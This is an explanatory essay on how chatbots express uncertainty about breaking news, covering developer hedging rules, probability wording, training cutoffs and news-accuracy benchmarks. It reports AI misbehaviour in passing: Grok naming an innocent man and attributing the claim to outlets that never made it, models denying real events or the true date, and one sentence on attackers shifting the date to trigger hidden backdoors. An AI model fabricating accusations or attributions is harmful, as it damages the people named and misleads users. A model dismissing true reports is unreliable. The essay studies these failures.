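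The notice is a good template for a dated claim because it gives the time, the source and a warning that the information may be out of date. But Anthropic's staff wrote it by hand about their own products, and nobody could do that for everything in the news.

The prompt of 1 September 2026 for a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.1, is more detailed about individual facts. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) requires Claude to flag each name, figure or web address it cannot verify, right where it appears in the answer. If Claude has no real basis for one, it should say it does not know. For breaking news this is more useful than a general disclaimer, because the reader can see which part of the answer is weak.

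### OpenAI's test for when to hedge

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). The rules below come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026, when it clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It should hedge more explicitly the less sure it is and the more a wrong answer could harm the user. A shipping manager deciding whether to send staff back to the docks needs to hear about the uncertainty, because the decision might depend on whether the probability is 10% or 31%. Someone who is just curious about the port may act the same either way.

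OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Because the model can't be certain in advance that its answer will be right, the ranking isn't enough to determine when it should hedge. That also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it.

Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.75, 0, −0.5 and −2 points, and the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. The expected values are then:

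- Confident answer: *p* − 2(1 − *p*)
- Hedged answer: 0.75*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*)
- No answer: 0

The model should hedge rather than stay silent when *p* is above 0.40, and answer confidently when *p* is above about 0.86. If a mistake could hurt someone, a wrong hedged answer might be worth −1 and a wrong confident answer −10, which raises the thresholds to about 0.57 and 0.97. At noon the model's best guess about the port is an accident, with a probability of 0.69, so it should hedge in both cases.

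The ranking has a weakness. Before noon, the probability of an accident is 0.90 and nobody has reported a cause. By the same arithmetic, the model would score the most points at the lower stakes by stating flatly that the explosion was an accident. Most readers would think someone had established the cause, when the model had only considered how past explosions turned out. A good answer therefore has to give the basis of a belief as well as its strength.

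In an example from OpenAI, a user asks why one company, Acme, wants to acquire another. The approved answer attributes its account of Acme's interest to reports, uses "might" to suggest a further possible motive, and adds that neither company has officially confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects an answer that states the motive as fact. It also rejects one that calls the whole matter speculation and stops there, because that withholds what the reports contain.

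In another example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer comes after a web search and gives a figure "as of January 8, 2025", with its source. The rejected answer also names a source and a year, but it uses the word "currently" to describe a figure from the 2022 census. The approved answer isn't ideal either, because it gives the estimate as "approximately 6,972,807", and a few paragraphs later OpenAI advises round numbers for uncertain quantities.

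OpenAI prefers conversational hedges such as "I think" or "if my information is up to date", and tells its models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. These guidelines are defaults that context can override, and they are also goals. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that the Spec is partly a target for behaviour its models do not yet show perfectly.

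Both companies also want fewer caveats. Anthropic tells Claude to keep disclaimers brief and spend most of a response on the main answer, and its prompt for an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, limited caveats to one sentence. OpenAI promoted a March 2026 update to ChatGPT partly for having fewer unnecessary caveats. A model can use fewer caveats and still be honest if it puts the uncertainty into the main claim. For example, "It was probably an accident" is shorter than "It was an accident" followed by a disclaimer.

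### Withholding, dating or searching

A developer can choose from three basic policies for questions about unfolding events. The model can withhold judgement, give its best answer with a date, or search before it answers.

The case for withholding judgement is strongest when a mistake would hurt someone outside the conversation, as when Grok named an innocent man after the Kirk shooting. Readers would have lost very little by waiting an hour for the name, but the man could not undo the damage. A model without search also has no evidence about the event beyond the user's question, so its opinion adds little. Anthropic once applied this policy broadly. Under the 2024 wording, preserved in an earlier copy of the archive (Anthropic's *System Prompts*), Claude could discuss an event after its training cutoff as the user presented it but should not speculate about current events. However, a model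 that always withholds judgement is useless to people who have to decide something now. It also leaves out relevant information from its training, such as how often port explosions turn out to be accidents.

A model can give its best answer along with the date of its information. Most facts do not change in any given month, so the last known officeholder is usually still in office, and if not, the claim is still true as of its date. This policy also works offline and costs nothing. It fails when the reader ignores the date or the model undermines it. Perplexity undermined it by dating its claim about Maduro's presidency and then denying the invasion without a date. The policy also helps little with events that began after the cutoff, because the model can give only background.

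Searching first is the only policy that gives the model new evidence. One search would probably have prevented both wrong answers about Venezuela. Anthropic and OpenAI both favour searching first when the tool is available. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.7 to use a search tool before asking the user to look something up, and OpenAI wants its models to try sources such as the web before they question the user. Searching does take time and money, and in the first hour of an event it may return mostly rumours. A model that believes whatever it finds would be better off not searching, but that is a better argument for judging sources carefully than for not searching.

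Even after searching, the model must choose between giving a dated answer and not answering, and it can make that choice separately for each claim. In a single response, it might report the explosion and the number of injured, give a tentative view on the cause, and decline to name a suspect.

| What is at stake | Search available | No search |
|---|---|---|
| Little, such as settling an argument between friends | Search if the fact could have changed, then give a dated answer | Give the last known answer with its date |
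| The user's safety or money | Search, give the latest official advice and the time of it | State that it has no current information, direct the user to the authorities, and offer only background that is safe to act on |
| Someone else's reputation or safety | Search, and attribute any accusation to a named authority | Withhold the accusation |

### Words and numbers for probability

"Probably" and "unlikely" are easy to read, but people disagree about what they mean. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered this after a 1951 intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that he had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

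One remedy is to fix the meaning of each phrase. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for US intelligence analysts, does this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, does too, but it uses a different scale.

| Phrase | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, or virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
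| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, or exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

At noon a deliberate explosion is "unlikely" on both scales. At 40%, an intelligence analyst would call it "unlikely" and a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The final credence of 0.6% is below the intelligence scale's minimum of 1%. A model trained on text from both professions, and from everyone else, has no single meaning of "unlikely" to rely on.

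Defining probability words does not make readers use the definitions. Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues gave IPCC sentences to people in 24 countries (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings came closer to the official meanings when the sentence also gave the numerical range. This suggests that a model should add a number to the word, as in "unlikely (about 30%)", when the probability matters.

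Phrases that convey similar probabilities can also lead people to different decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The directionality of verbal probability expressions*, found that people were far more willing to recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose effect was "quite uncertain", even though they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. Before the cause of an event is known, "a possible attack" and "probably an accident" can both be accurate, but the first draws attention to the attack. A model should lead with the more probable explanation unless the user needs to prepare for the less probable one.

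OpenAI's default against percentages is defensible because a figure such as 31% looks like the result of a calculation, when the model may have produced it with no more care than the word "unlikely". The later section on keeping stated confidence accurate discusses whether such figures match the model's actual error rate. Developers may also fear that admitting uncertainty reduces trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this with statistics such as unemployment figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement reduced it more. Those experiments concerned uncertain quantities, so they are indirect evidence about how people react to a stated probability of an attack, but they suggest that numbers are less off-putting than developers may assume.

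Conversational hedges can work too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with first-person hedges like the one in the title, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker, statistically insignificant effect. Ordinary words therefore seem good enough for casual questions. For a decision with serious consequences, a phrase with a rounded number is better, and OpenAI's rule should probably make an exception for such cases even if the user hasn't asked for a number.

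A probability also doesn't show how easily it might change. An estimate of 31% based on one anonymous official could double or fall to near zero within an hour, while the same figure based on years of accident records would barely move. The intelligence standard treats likelihood and confidence separately and bars analysts from stating both in one sentence, because readers confuse them. The IPCC also has a separate confidence scale, based on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. A chatbot can convey this second kind of uncertainty most simply by describing the evidence, such as by saying "this rests on one unnamed official".

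### What reporters do with a developing story

Reporters routinely describe evidence this way, mainly through attribution, which means telling readers who made a claim. "An official called the explosion deliberate, the outlet reported" can remain true even if the explosion was an accident. Attribution also separates the report from the claim it contains, as Bayes' rule requires.

Attribution helps only if it leads back to the origin of the claim. "Six outlets report that the blast was deliberate" is misleading, even if accurate, when five of them are repeating the first. "Reportedly" is worse because it names no source. The named sources must also have made the claim. In the Kirk case, Grok attributed its false identification to three news organisations that had never made it.

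Unnamed sources need extra care. The Associated Press, a US news agency, uses them only if the source is reliable and in a position to know, and the information is vital to the story and unavailable on the record. It does not accept opinion or speculation from them. A chatbot can't interview the official in the port case, but it can tell the reader that the official is unnamed and whether the outlet explained how the official would know.

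When a model writes about a fast-moving event, "as of today" is too vague, and it should give a time, as live news pages do for each entry. It needs to be careful about which time it gives, because an answer written at two o'clock may rest on a noon report about an explosion at eleven. The time of the report shows readers how old the evidence is, and the time of the search shows them what the model could have missed.

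Many newsrooms also divide a developing story into what they have confirmed, what others have reported and what nobody yet knows. At noon the explosion is confirmed, the claim that it was deliberate is only reported, and the cause is unknown. Listing the unknowns keeps readers from assuming that anything left unmentioned has been denied. But the reported claims may come from the interior minister or from an anonymous account, so a model should still indicate how much it believes each one. Newspapers often leave that judgement to the reader, but someone who asks a chatbot "Was it deliberate?" is asking the model to make it.

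### Answers for the port explosion

Suppose a user asks whether the explosion was deliberate, and the model can search. Before any report about the cause, it could answer:

> Nobody has reported a cause as of 11:40 this morning. About nine in ten explosions like this are accidents, so an accident is more likely.

This answer gives a best guess and makes clear that it comes from past explosions. After the first report at noon, a good answer would be:

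> Probably not, though I'd put the chance at about 30%. One outlet reported at noon that an unnamed official called the explosion deliberate. As of 12:15 I can't find a second source or a public statement from investigators.

An overconfident version of the same answer might be:

> Yes. Officials have confirmed that the explosion was a deliberate attack.

It turns one official into several and an anonymous remark into a confirmation. It also leaves out the outlet and the time, so a reader who later hears of the outlet's retraction would not know that it concerned this claim. Stating certainty when the evidence supports a probability of 0.308 gives an expected Brier score of 0.69, compared with 0.21 for stating 0.308.

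An overhedged version fails differently:

> It's hard to say. Some reports suggest it may possibly have been deliberate, but the situation is evolving, so please check reliable sources.

A reader learns almost nothing from this answer. It leaves out which explanation is more likely, who made the claim and when. Though cautious, it also contains an error, since "some reports" implies more than one. If the reader takes it to mean an even chance, the expected Brier score is 0.25, only slightly worse than the honest answer's. The difference is small because the score measures only the probability a reader takes away, not the other information the answer should have contained.

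By two o'clock five more outlets have the story:

> The claim is still probably false, with about a 30% chance of being true. Six outlets are now running it, but the five newer stories all cite the first, which relies on a single unnamed official. As of 2:15, there is no independent confirmation.

The probability and its wording stay the same because the evidence has not changed. Switching from "probably not" to "possibly" would suggest a change in belief that the repeated headlines do not justify. The answer also explains why the six headlines count as one report, since a user who has just seen all six is likely to wonder.

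The next day, after the retraction and the investigators' finding, the model can be brief:

> The explosion was almost certainly not deliberate. Investigators said this morning that a welding fire set it off. You may have seen a report yesterday that an official called it deliberate, but the outlet has retracted the report because the official didn't exist.

The answer gives no percentage because most readers would learn no more from "less than 1%" than from "almost certainly not". It mentions the retracted report for people who read that report the day before. If the model itself had repeated the report to this user, it should also correct its earlier statement, which a later section covers.

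Without search, the model would have to give the same answer at all four times:

> I can't look up recent news here, and my information ends in May 2026, so I don't know what caused this. Explosions like it are usually accidents. The port authority or a live news page will have the latest.

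## Giving the model a sense of the date and of which facts expire

The last of the port answers gives May 2026 as the end of the model's information. A single date is a simplification, because a model's information may run up to its cutoff on one subject but stop a year or two earlier on another. To judge whether its information is out of date, the model also needs today's date and an estimate of how long each kind of fact usually lasts.

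### Why the cutoff is blurred

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that software copies in periodic batches. The date of a batch is when the software copied the pages, which may have been written much earlier. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DatedGPT* that a page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s.

Training data can contain more old copies of a page than new ones. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well each model predicted each version, using perplexity, which is lower when the prediction is better. A model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best. RedPajama, an open model, was trained on a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its effective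 cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in its training data were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from web crawls, and the filters meant to remove duplicates had missed them.

A developer can correct for this by repeating the version it wants the model to learn. The Pile, an older open collection of training text, contains its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff of that month. Removing duplicates is normally good practice, but when Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats, the effective cutoff was earlier.

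Training text also covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. People keep writing about an event for years, so text that ends in May 2026 includes three years of writing about the events of early 2023 but only the first reports of anything from April 2026. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, questions whose answers change over time. Its answers fitted 2019 best, and the researchers suspect that thin coverage of recent years contributed.

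Coverage varies by subject too. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked models who held various positions during given periods. Models averaged about 80 out of 100 on heads of state, 56 on companies, 43 on athletes and 26 on organisations. These scores cover all periods, so they don't directly show when the models' knowledge of each subject ends. But a subject with little text overall probably has little recent text, so a stated cutoff is likely to be a better guide to what a model knows about presidents than about the directors of charities.

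Some evidence points to a much sharper cutoff. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models forecast events from before and after their cutoffs. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 at its cutoff of January 2025. Human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard, so the jump must come from what the models had read.

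The two findings are compatible. A forecasting question concerns one event, and the training text either includes the outcome or doesn't. A question about who runs a company has several answers in the training text, each correct at some time, and the model can give an old one even if the text also includes the newest. The cutoff is therefore only an upper limit on how recent an answer can be.

### Measuring a cutoff from outside

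Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's word probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide. *LLMLagBench* needs only the tested model's answers. Its developers had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 whose answers nobody could have reliably predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. The model that drafted the questions also grades each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then orders the grades by event date and looks for abrupt drops in the average.

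The results often disagree with the developer's stated cutoff, and even more often with the date the model itself gives when asked:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
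| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before its first drop, 0.93 between the two drops and 0.05 after the second. *LLMLagBench* suggests that such a pattern may reflect separate training phases, with a main body of text that ends early and a smaller amount added later. That may be right for some models, but 13 models from nine developers have a drop in February 2023, which is hard to explain by separate training schedules. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web text that all nine developers used may have changed.

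Refusals also complicate the measurement, because a model that has learned to decline questions about events after its official cutoff will look ignorant of them even if its training data covered them. *LLMLagBench* therefore counts refusals separately, but it can't recover the knowledge they hide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that the release date is the only firm limit on how recent the knowledge in a model's fixed weights can be. A developer can still add later facts through the system prompt.

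Most of the cutoff dates that the models in the table give for themselves are too early. GPT-OSS-120B gives a date nearly three years before OpenAI's date and two years before the measured drop. A developer should therefore state the cutoff in the system prompt instead of relying on the model's answer.

### Two ideas of the present year in one model

Even a model with an accurate cutoff in its prompt may not be consistent about what year it is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested for this inconsistency with two probes.

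The first probe uses verb tense. The researchers give a model the words "In 1960 there" and see how it continues. A high probability for "was" or "were" implies that the model treats 1960 as past, while "is", "are" or "will" implies that it treats 1960 as present or future. They repeat this for other years, and the model's implied current year is the first for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. In the second probe, they ask the model for the current year in ten wordings and average the answers.

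The tense probe estimated the training cutoffs of 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but have not yet had the further training that makes a chatbot. Its estimates differed from the real cutoffs by 0.85 years on average, or about ten months. Eight of the 13 were too early and one was too late. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues missed by 2.71 years on the same models, but the comparison is a little unfair because that method identifies the version of Wikipedia a model predicts best, not the end of its training text.

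The tense year comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, the tense year moved from 2022 or earlier to 2023 or later when pretraining switched to a second body of text. Simple counts of years and verbs in the two bodies of text moved the same way. The stated year settles only in later training on example conversations. Before that stage, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers to the ten wordings had a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, all ten answers were 2023. When the researchers added a fixed number to every year in the example conversations, the stated year moved by about the same number.

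In the larger OLMo 2 model, the researchers also found that information about tense lay along a single direction in the internal activity at the year in the prompt. Copying that activity from a prompt with a different year changed the verb to match. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year, because the parts of the network that mattered depended on how they worded the question.

They then tried to move both years to a new target:

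| Method | Stated year | Year implied by tense |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | Matched 94.6% of 351 targets | Matched 1.7% of 351 targets |
| Further training on text with shifted years | Within a year of all eight targets | Matched one of eight targets |
| Editing the weights for the stated year | Matched all eight targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing the weights for tense | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight targets |

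The 94.6% comes from a small OLMo 2 model trained with a date in its system prompt. Without that training, the same model stated the right year only 50.7% of the time, so developers have good reason to include dated prompts in training. Larger models from other families were also inconsistent. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year in its prompt, but its verbs matched that year for only 53.3% of targets, the best tense result of any model tested this way.

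These percentages overstate the problem for ordinary use. The target years ran from 1900 to 2250, but a chatbot usually needs to shift its sense of the present by only a year or two. The verb a model produces after a three-word fragment also doesn't show how it would answer a full question. The most likely practical harm is a slip such as stating today's date correctly and then describing last spring's election as upcoming.

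A date can affect which fact a model recalls. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied prompts such as "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct club depends on the year. In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, blocking access to the year made the correct answer less probable. But the experiment used only questions that the models already answered correctly for at least two different years, so it shows how a date can select a fact but doesn't measure how often it does. The year was in the question itself, not in a system prompt, so a cautious developer could have the model restate "Who runs the port?" as "Who runs the port as of December 2026?" before it answers or searches.

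### Training on text with dates

Most training text has no reliable date attached. If half the articles about a basketball player name one team and half name another, the model may learn to give each team a moderate probability, with no way to tell which is current.

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each training passage. They trained a version of T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, on labelled news from 2010 to 2018, and compared it with one trained on the same news without labels. When asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the unlabelled model answered Janet Yellen, who had left in 2018, and the labelled model correctly answered Jerome Powell. On changing facts from 2019 and 2020, which neither was trained on, the labelled model scored 22.2 out of 100 and the unlabelled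 one 19.8. The labelled model was better at keeping answers that had stayed the same, but neither could predict the changes.

Labels also reduced the training needed to update the model. When trained on a mixture of old and new articles, it reached accuracy similar to that of a full retraining in a thirtieth of the steps, and it forgot little. One weakness of the method, which Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge, is that an article published in 2018 may describe something that happened in 1990.

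Zhao and colleagues took Llama 2 after pretraining and trained it further on questions paired with the answers that were correct in a chosen year. They used only questions that the model could already answer some of the time, because training it on unfamiliar facts might encourage it to make things up. The aim was to make the model favor the chosen year's answers among those it had already learned. Its score on 2022 answers rose by up to 62% relative to the original model, on questions from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions. Adding "as of" and a year to the question helped too, but less.

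One variant is especially useful for provisional beliefs because it dates each fact separately. For each training question, the researchers found the latest year for which Llama 2 seemed to know the answer, and trained the model to begin its answer with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by that year. A general cutoff would make the model's knowledge of an obscure company look as recent as its knowledge of a president.

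*TiMoE* (2025) trains separate parts of a model, called experts, on text from different periods. It answers a question using only the experts whose text is no later than the question's date, which keeps later knowledge out of answers about the past. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's internal activity carries a trace of the order in which it learned things. After six stages of training, a simple classifier could tell names from the first and last stages apart more than 90% of the time for synthetic data. After 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, its accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could in principle use this trace to prefer newer information, but only if its developer had trained it in roughly chronological order.

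Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested how training on data in chronological order affects language models. They invented 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained small models on the same records either in date order or shuffled. The models trained in date order knew the latest facts well but forgot earlier ones. They also needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact.

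Models trained on records in date order learned to make little use of dates, even when every record carried one. Neighbouring records of a person usually agree, so the year adds almost nothing to the prediction. In shuffled text, records that name different employers for the same person appear close together, so the model needs the year to predict the right one. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about both 2019 and today therefore has a reason to shuffle dated text, although the model will then update more slowly. Zhao and Zhu also propose a mixed arrangement that preserves stable history while keeping updates fast. Their models had at most 682 million weights, so the size of the trade-off in a commercial model is unknown.

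A strict cutoff does not by itself teach a model to recognize what its training data lacks. Yan and colleagues trained twelve models, each on text collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024, mainly to test financial forecasts without leaking the outcomes. When they asked the 2024 model about Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic released in February 2025, it made up an answer.

### Estimating whether a remembered fact still holds

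Suppose a model last knew who held an office 14 months ago. If holders of that office serve 48 months on average, and a change is equally likely in every month, the chance of a change in any one month is about 1/48. The chance of 14 months without one is then (47/48)¹⁴, or about 0.745. Allowing a change at any moment, rather than once a month, gives a simpler formula, where *t* is the age of the information and *T* is the average duration:

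P(still true) = exp(−*t*/*T*)

For the officeholder this is exp(−14/48), or about 0.75. The same formula gives very different results for other facts. The durations below are assumptions for illustration:

| Fact | Average duration | Still true after 1 month | Still true after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital city | 200 years | 0.9996 | 0.994 |
| An officeholder | 48 months | 0.98 | 0.75 |
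| A football club's head coach | 18 months | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| A price that changes about weekly | 1 week | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

The model can state the capital without a warning. It should date its answer about the officeholder and search if it can. An old price gives only a rough idea of the likely range. Dhingra and colleagues similarly contrast Alaska's capital, which will probably be the same in twenty years, with its governor, whom almost nobody could predict that far ahead. They also found that their labelled model lost confidence faster in facts that had changed before, a subject for the later section on keeping stated confidence accurate.

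Estimates of the information's age should account for the subject as well as the official cutoff. If the model's knowledge of this office is a year older than its cutoff suggests, *t* is 26 months and the probability falls to 0.58. The model should also treat this probability as a prior and update it on new evidence using Bayes' rule. If a user mentions a new officeholder, and such a mention is ten times more probable when the office has changed hands, a prior of 0.75 that the old holder remains falls to about 0.23.

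A constant rate is misleading when changes follow a calendar. For example, a president with a fixed four-year term might have a 2% chance of leaving early during these 14 months and an even chance of winning the next election. The probability that the president is still in office is 0.98 if no handover date falls within the period and about 0.49 if one does. The formula gives 0.75 in both cases. Election dates and term lengths are usually in a model's stored knowledge, so it should check them before using an average.

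The rate at which facts go out of date also changes as an event unfolds. A death toll may go out of date within an hour on the first day and then stay the same for years. For the port explosion, a model should treat the noon casualty count as stale by evening, but a count from the final investigation as nearly permanent.

The model needs to know today's date to do any of this. If its prompt doesn't include the date, the model should guess about a year after its training cutoff rather than the cutoff month itself. The later guess will usually be closer, because developers release models months after the cutoff and people use them long after that.

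### Models that reject the true date

Some models make mistakes about the date even when they have it. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a model that denied it was 2025 and "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Two months earlier, Simon Willison had asked Nano Banana, a Google image model, about key events of December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite both posts as examples of the harm a mistaken sense of time can do.

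Karpathy's model seems to have assumed that no time had passed since its training text ended. On that assumption, any later date must be false, and real news from that date looks like fiction or a test. ChatGPT made a similar mistake when it denied the Venezuela raid, treating a true report as misinformation. Willison's example is stranger because the model rejected a month that its own training data should have covered, which fits the general tendency of models to place their cutoffs too early.

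Such a model gives the true date a prior probability near zero, so by Bayes' rule even good evidence barely changes its estimate. But every conversation with a released model takes place after its training ended, so the model should expect a date later than its cutoff. A date well before the cutoff would be a much better reason for suspicion.

Models also differ in how they treat dates that really are in the future. Zhu and colleagues asked models who would hold various positions in 2050 and counted "Unknown" as the right answer. GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time and Llama 3-8B only 2%. A model that accepts later dates as real therefore still needs to distinguish dates that could plausibly be the present from dates too far ahead for anyone to know about.

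The simplest remedy is to have the developer's software put the date from a reliable clock in the system prompt, and to include such prompts in training. A date from a user deserves less trust. Van Adrichem and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate the current year to trigger harmful behaviour hidden in a model. But the model can disagree with a user about the date without accusing them of a trick. If it can search, it can usually settle the question by checking the publication dates of recent news.

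## Finding and judging reports newer than the model

A model given today's date can identify when its stored information is old, but it needs new reports to replace that information. A chatbot with a search tool decides whether to search, writes a query, chooses which results to read, extracts the relevant claim, and then composes an answer.

A chatbot can fail at each step. ChatGPT probably denied the Venezuela raid because it never searched. A query can repeat a mistake in the user's question. If the user asks why saboteurs attacked the port, a search for "port saboteurs" will mostly return pages that mention sabotage. The chatbot may also choose a page that is about the right subject but gives a different figure from the one the user wants, or a figure for a different period.

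Extraction fails when the chatbot has a useful page but misreads it. In February 2026 researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how much each episode of a Canadian television series had cost. The BBC had reported less than C$5m (US$3.6m). Claude found "$3.6 million" in another publication and answered C$3.6m, although two of its other sources gave the limit as five million. Composing fails when the chatbot fills a gap with a guess. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro when a town councillor learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting. The BBC's answer was after 17:00, but Gemini answered about 15:30, a time it had estimated from the length of the lockdown.

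### Two weeks of same-day news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded both mistakes in a trial that ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the stories into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about specific details, and six chatbots with web search answered all of them. On four days, the researchers also gave four of the chatbots English questions with a false detail added.

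| Model | Released | Correct on same-day news | Correct when the question held a false detail | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
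| GPT-4o mini, search version | March 2025 | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so these scores apply to the chatbots of early 2026. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its small lead over Grok 4 is hard to interpret.

Chatbots score higher on multiple-choice questions because they can eliminate options. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Overall accuracy fell from 87% with them to about 71% without, and individual models lost between 11 and 22 points. Ordinary users don't supply a list of possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to the accuracy they get.

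Switching off search lowered the models' accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. This was still above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, because many news stories are new developments in matters covered in the models' training data.

Every model did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often used English pages, and the source they cited most for Hindi questions was English Wikipedia. One BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English maritime sites gave 10% to 12%, and a chatbot that used the English sites answered with their figure. BBC Hindi also carries more local news, which the models did worse on in every language. The researchers sent all queries from servers in the United States, so a user in India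 might get better results.

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types. Grouped by step, they look like this:

| Step | Fault | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Searching and writing the query | The chatbot found no relevant page, or too little | 38.8% |
| Choosing pages | It used a page on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| Extracting the claim | It misread the page, or attached a fact to the wrong person, date or condition | 11.1% |
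| Composing the answer | It overrode the evidence, or garbled a correct answer | 17.4% |

Retrieval therefore accounts for more than 70% of the errors. The split is approximate, since the three models all agreed on only 54.5% of the cases. Some answers counted as errors were reasonable. When asked for the average audience of the series *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season. The researchers marked this wrong because the BBC had written "about six million".

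All the questions had settled answers, at least in the BBC's reporting. In the April test, graders also counted replies such as "I could not find" as wrong. The study therefore measures how well chatbots find a published fact and does not show whether they hedge well when the facts are in dispute.

The questions with a false detail come closest to testing caution. In one, the researchers asked what share of a policy plan the White House had carried out, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC article gave 53% but credited a different organisation, so the correct choice was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". The four chatbots scored between 19% and 70% on questions with a false detail, compared with between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions in the same period.

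Those scores probably exaggerate the problem. A good reply to the Heritage question would be "53%, but that count comes from another group", and the format did not allow that answer. The last column of the first table is better evidence, because it records whether the chatbot pointed out the false detail anywhere in its reasoning. GPT-5 did so only 36% of the time and Claude 78%, though Claude often chose one of the misleading answers anyway.

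### Whether language models must keep failing on news

Marcus argues that such failures are inherent in language models because of how they learn. The models pick up which words go together in their training text, he says, but "lack stable, revisable world models". A world model is an internal account of how things stand, such as who governs which country, that new information can change. In his view, search is an addition of uncertain reliability, and companies use large numbers of people to correct mistakes one at a time, a task that never ends because each new event produces more.

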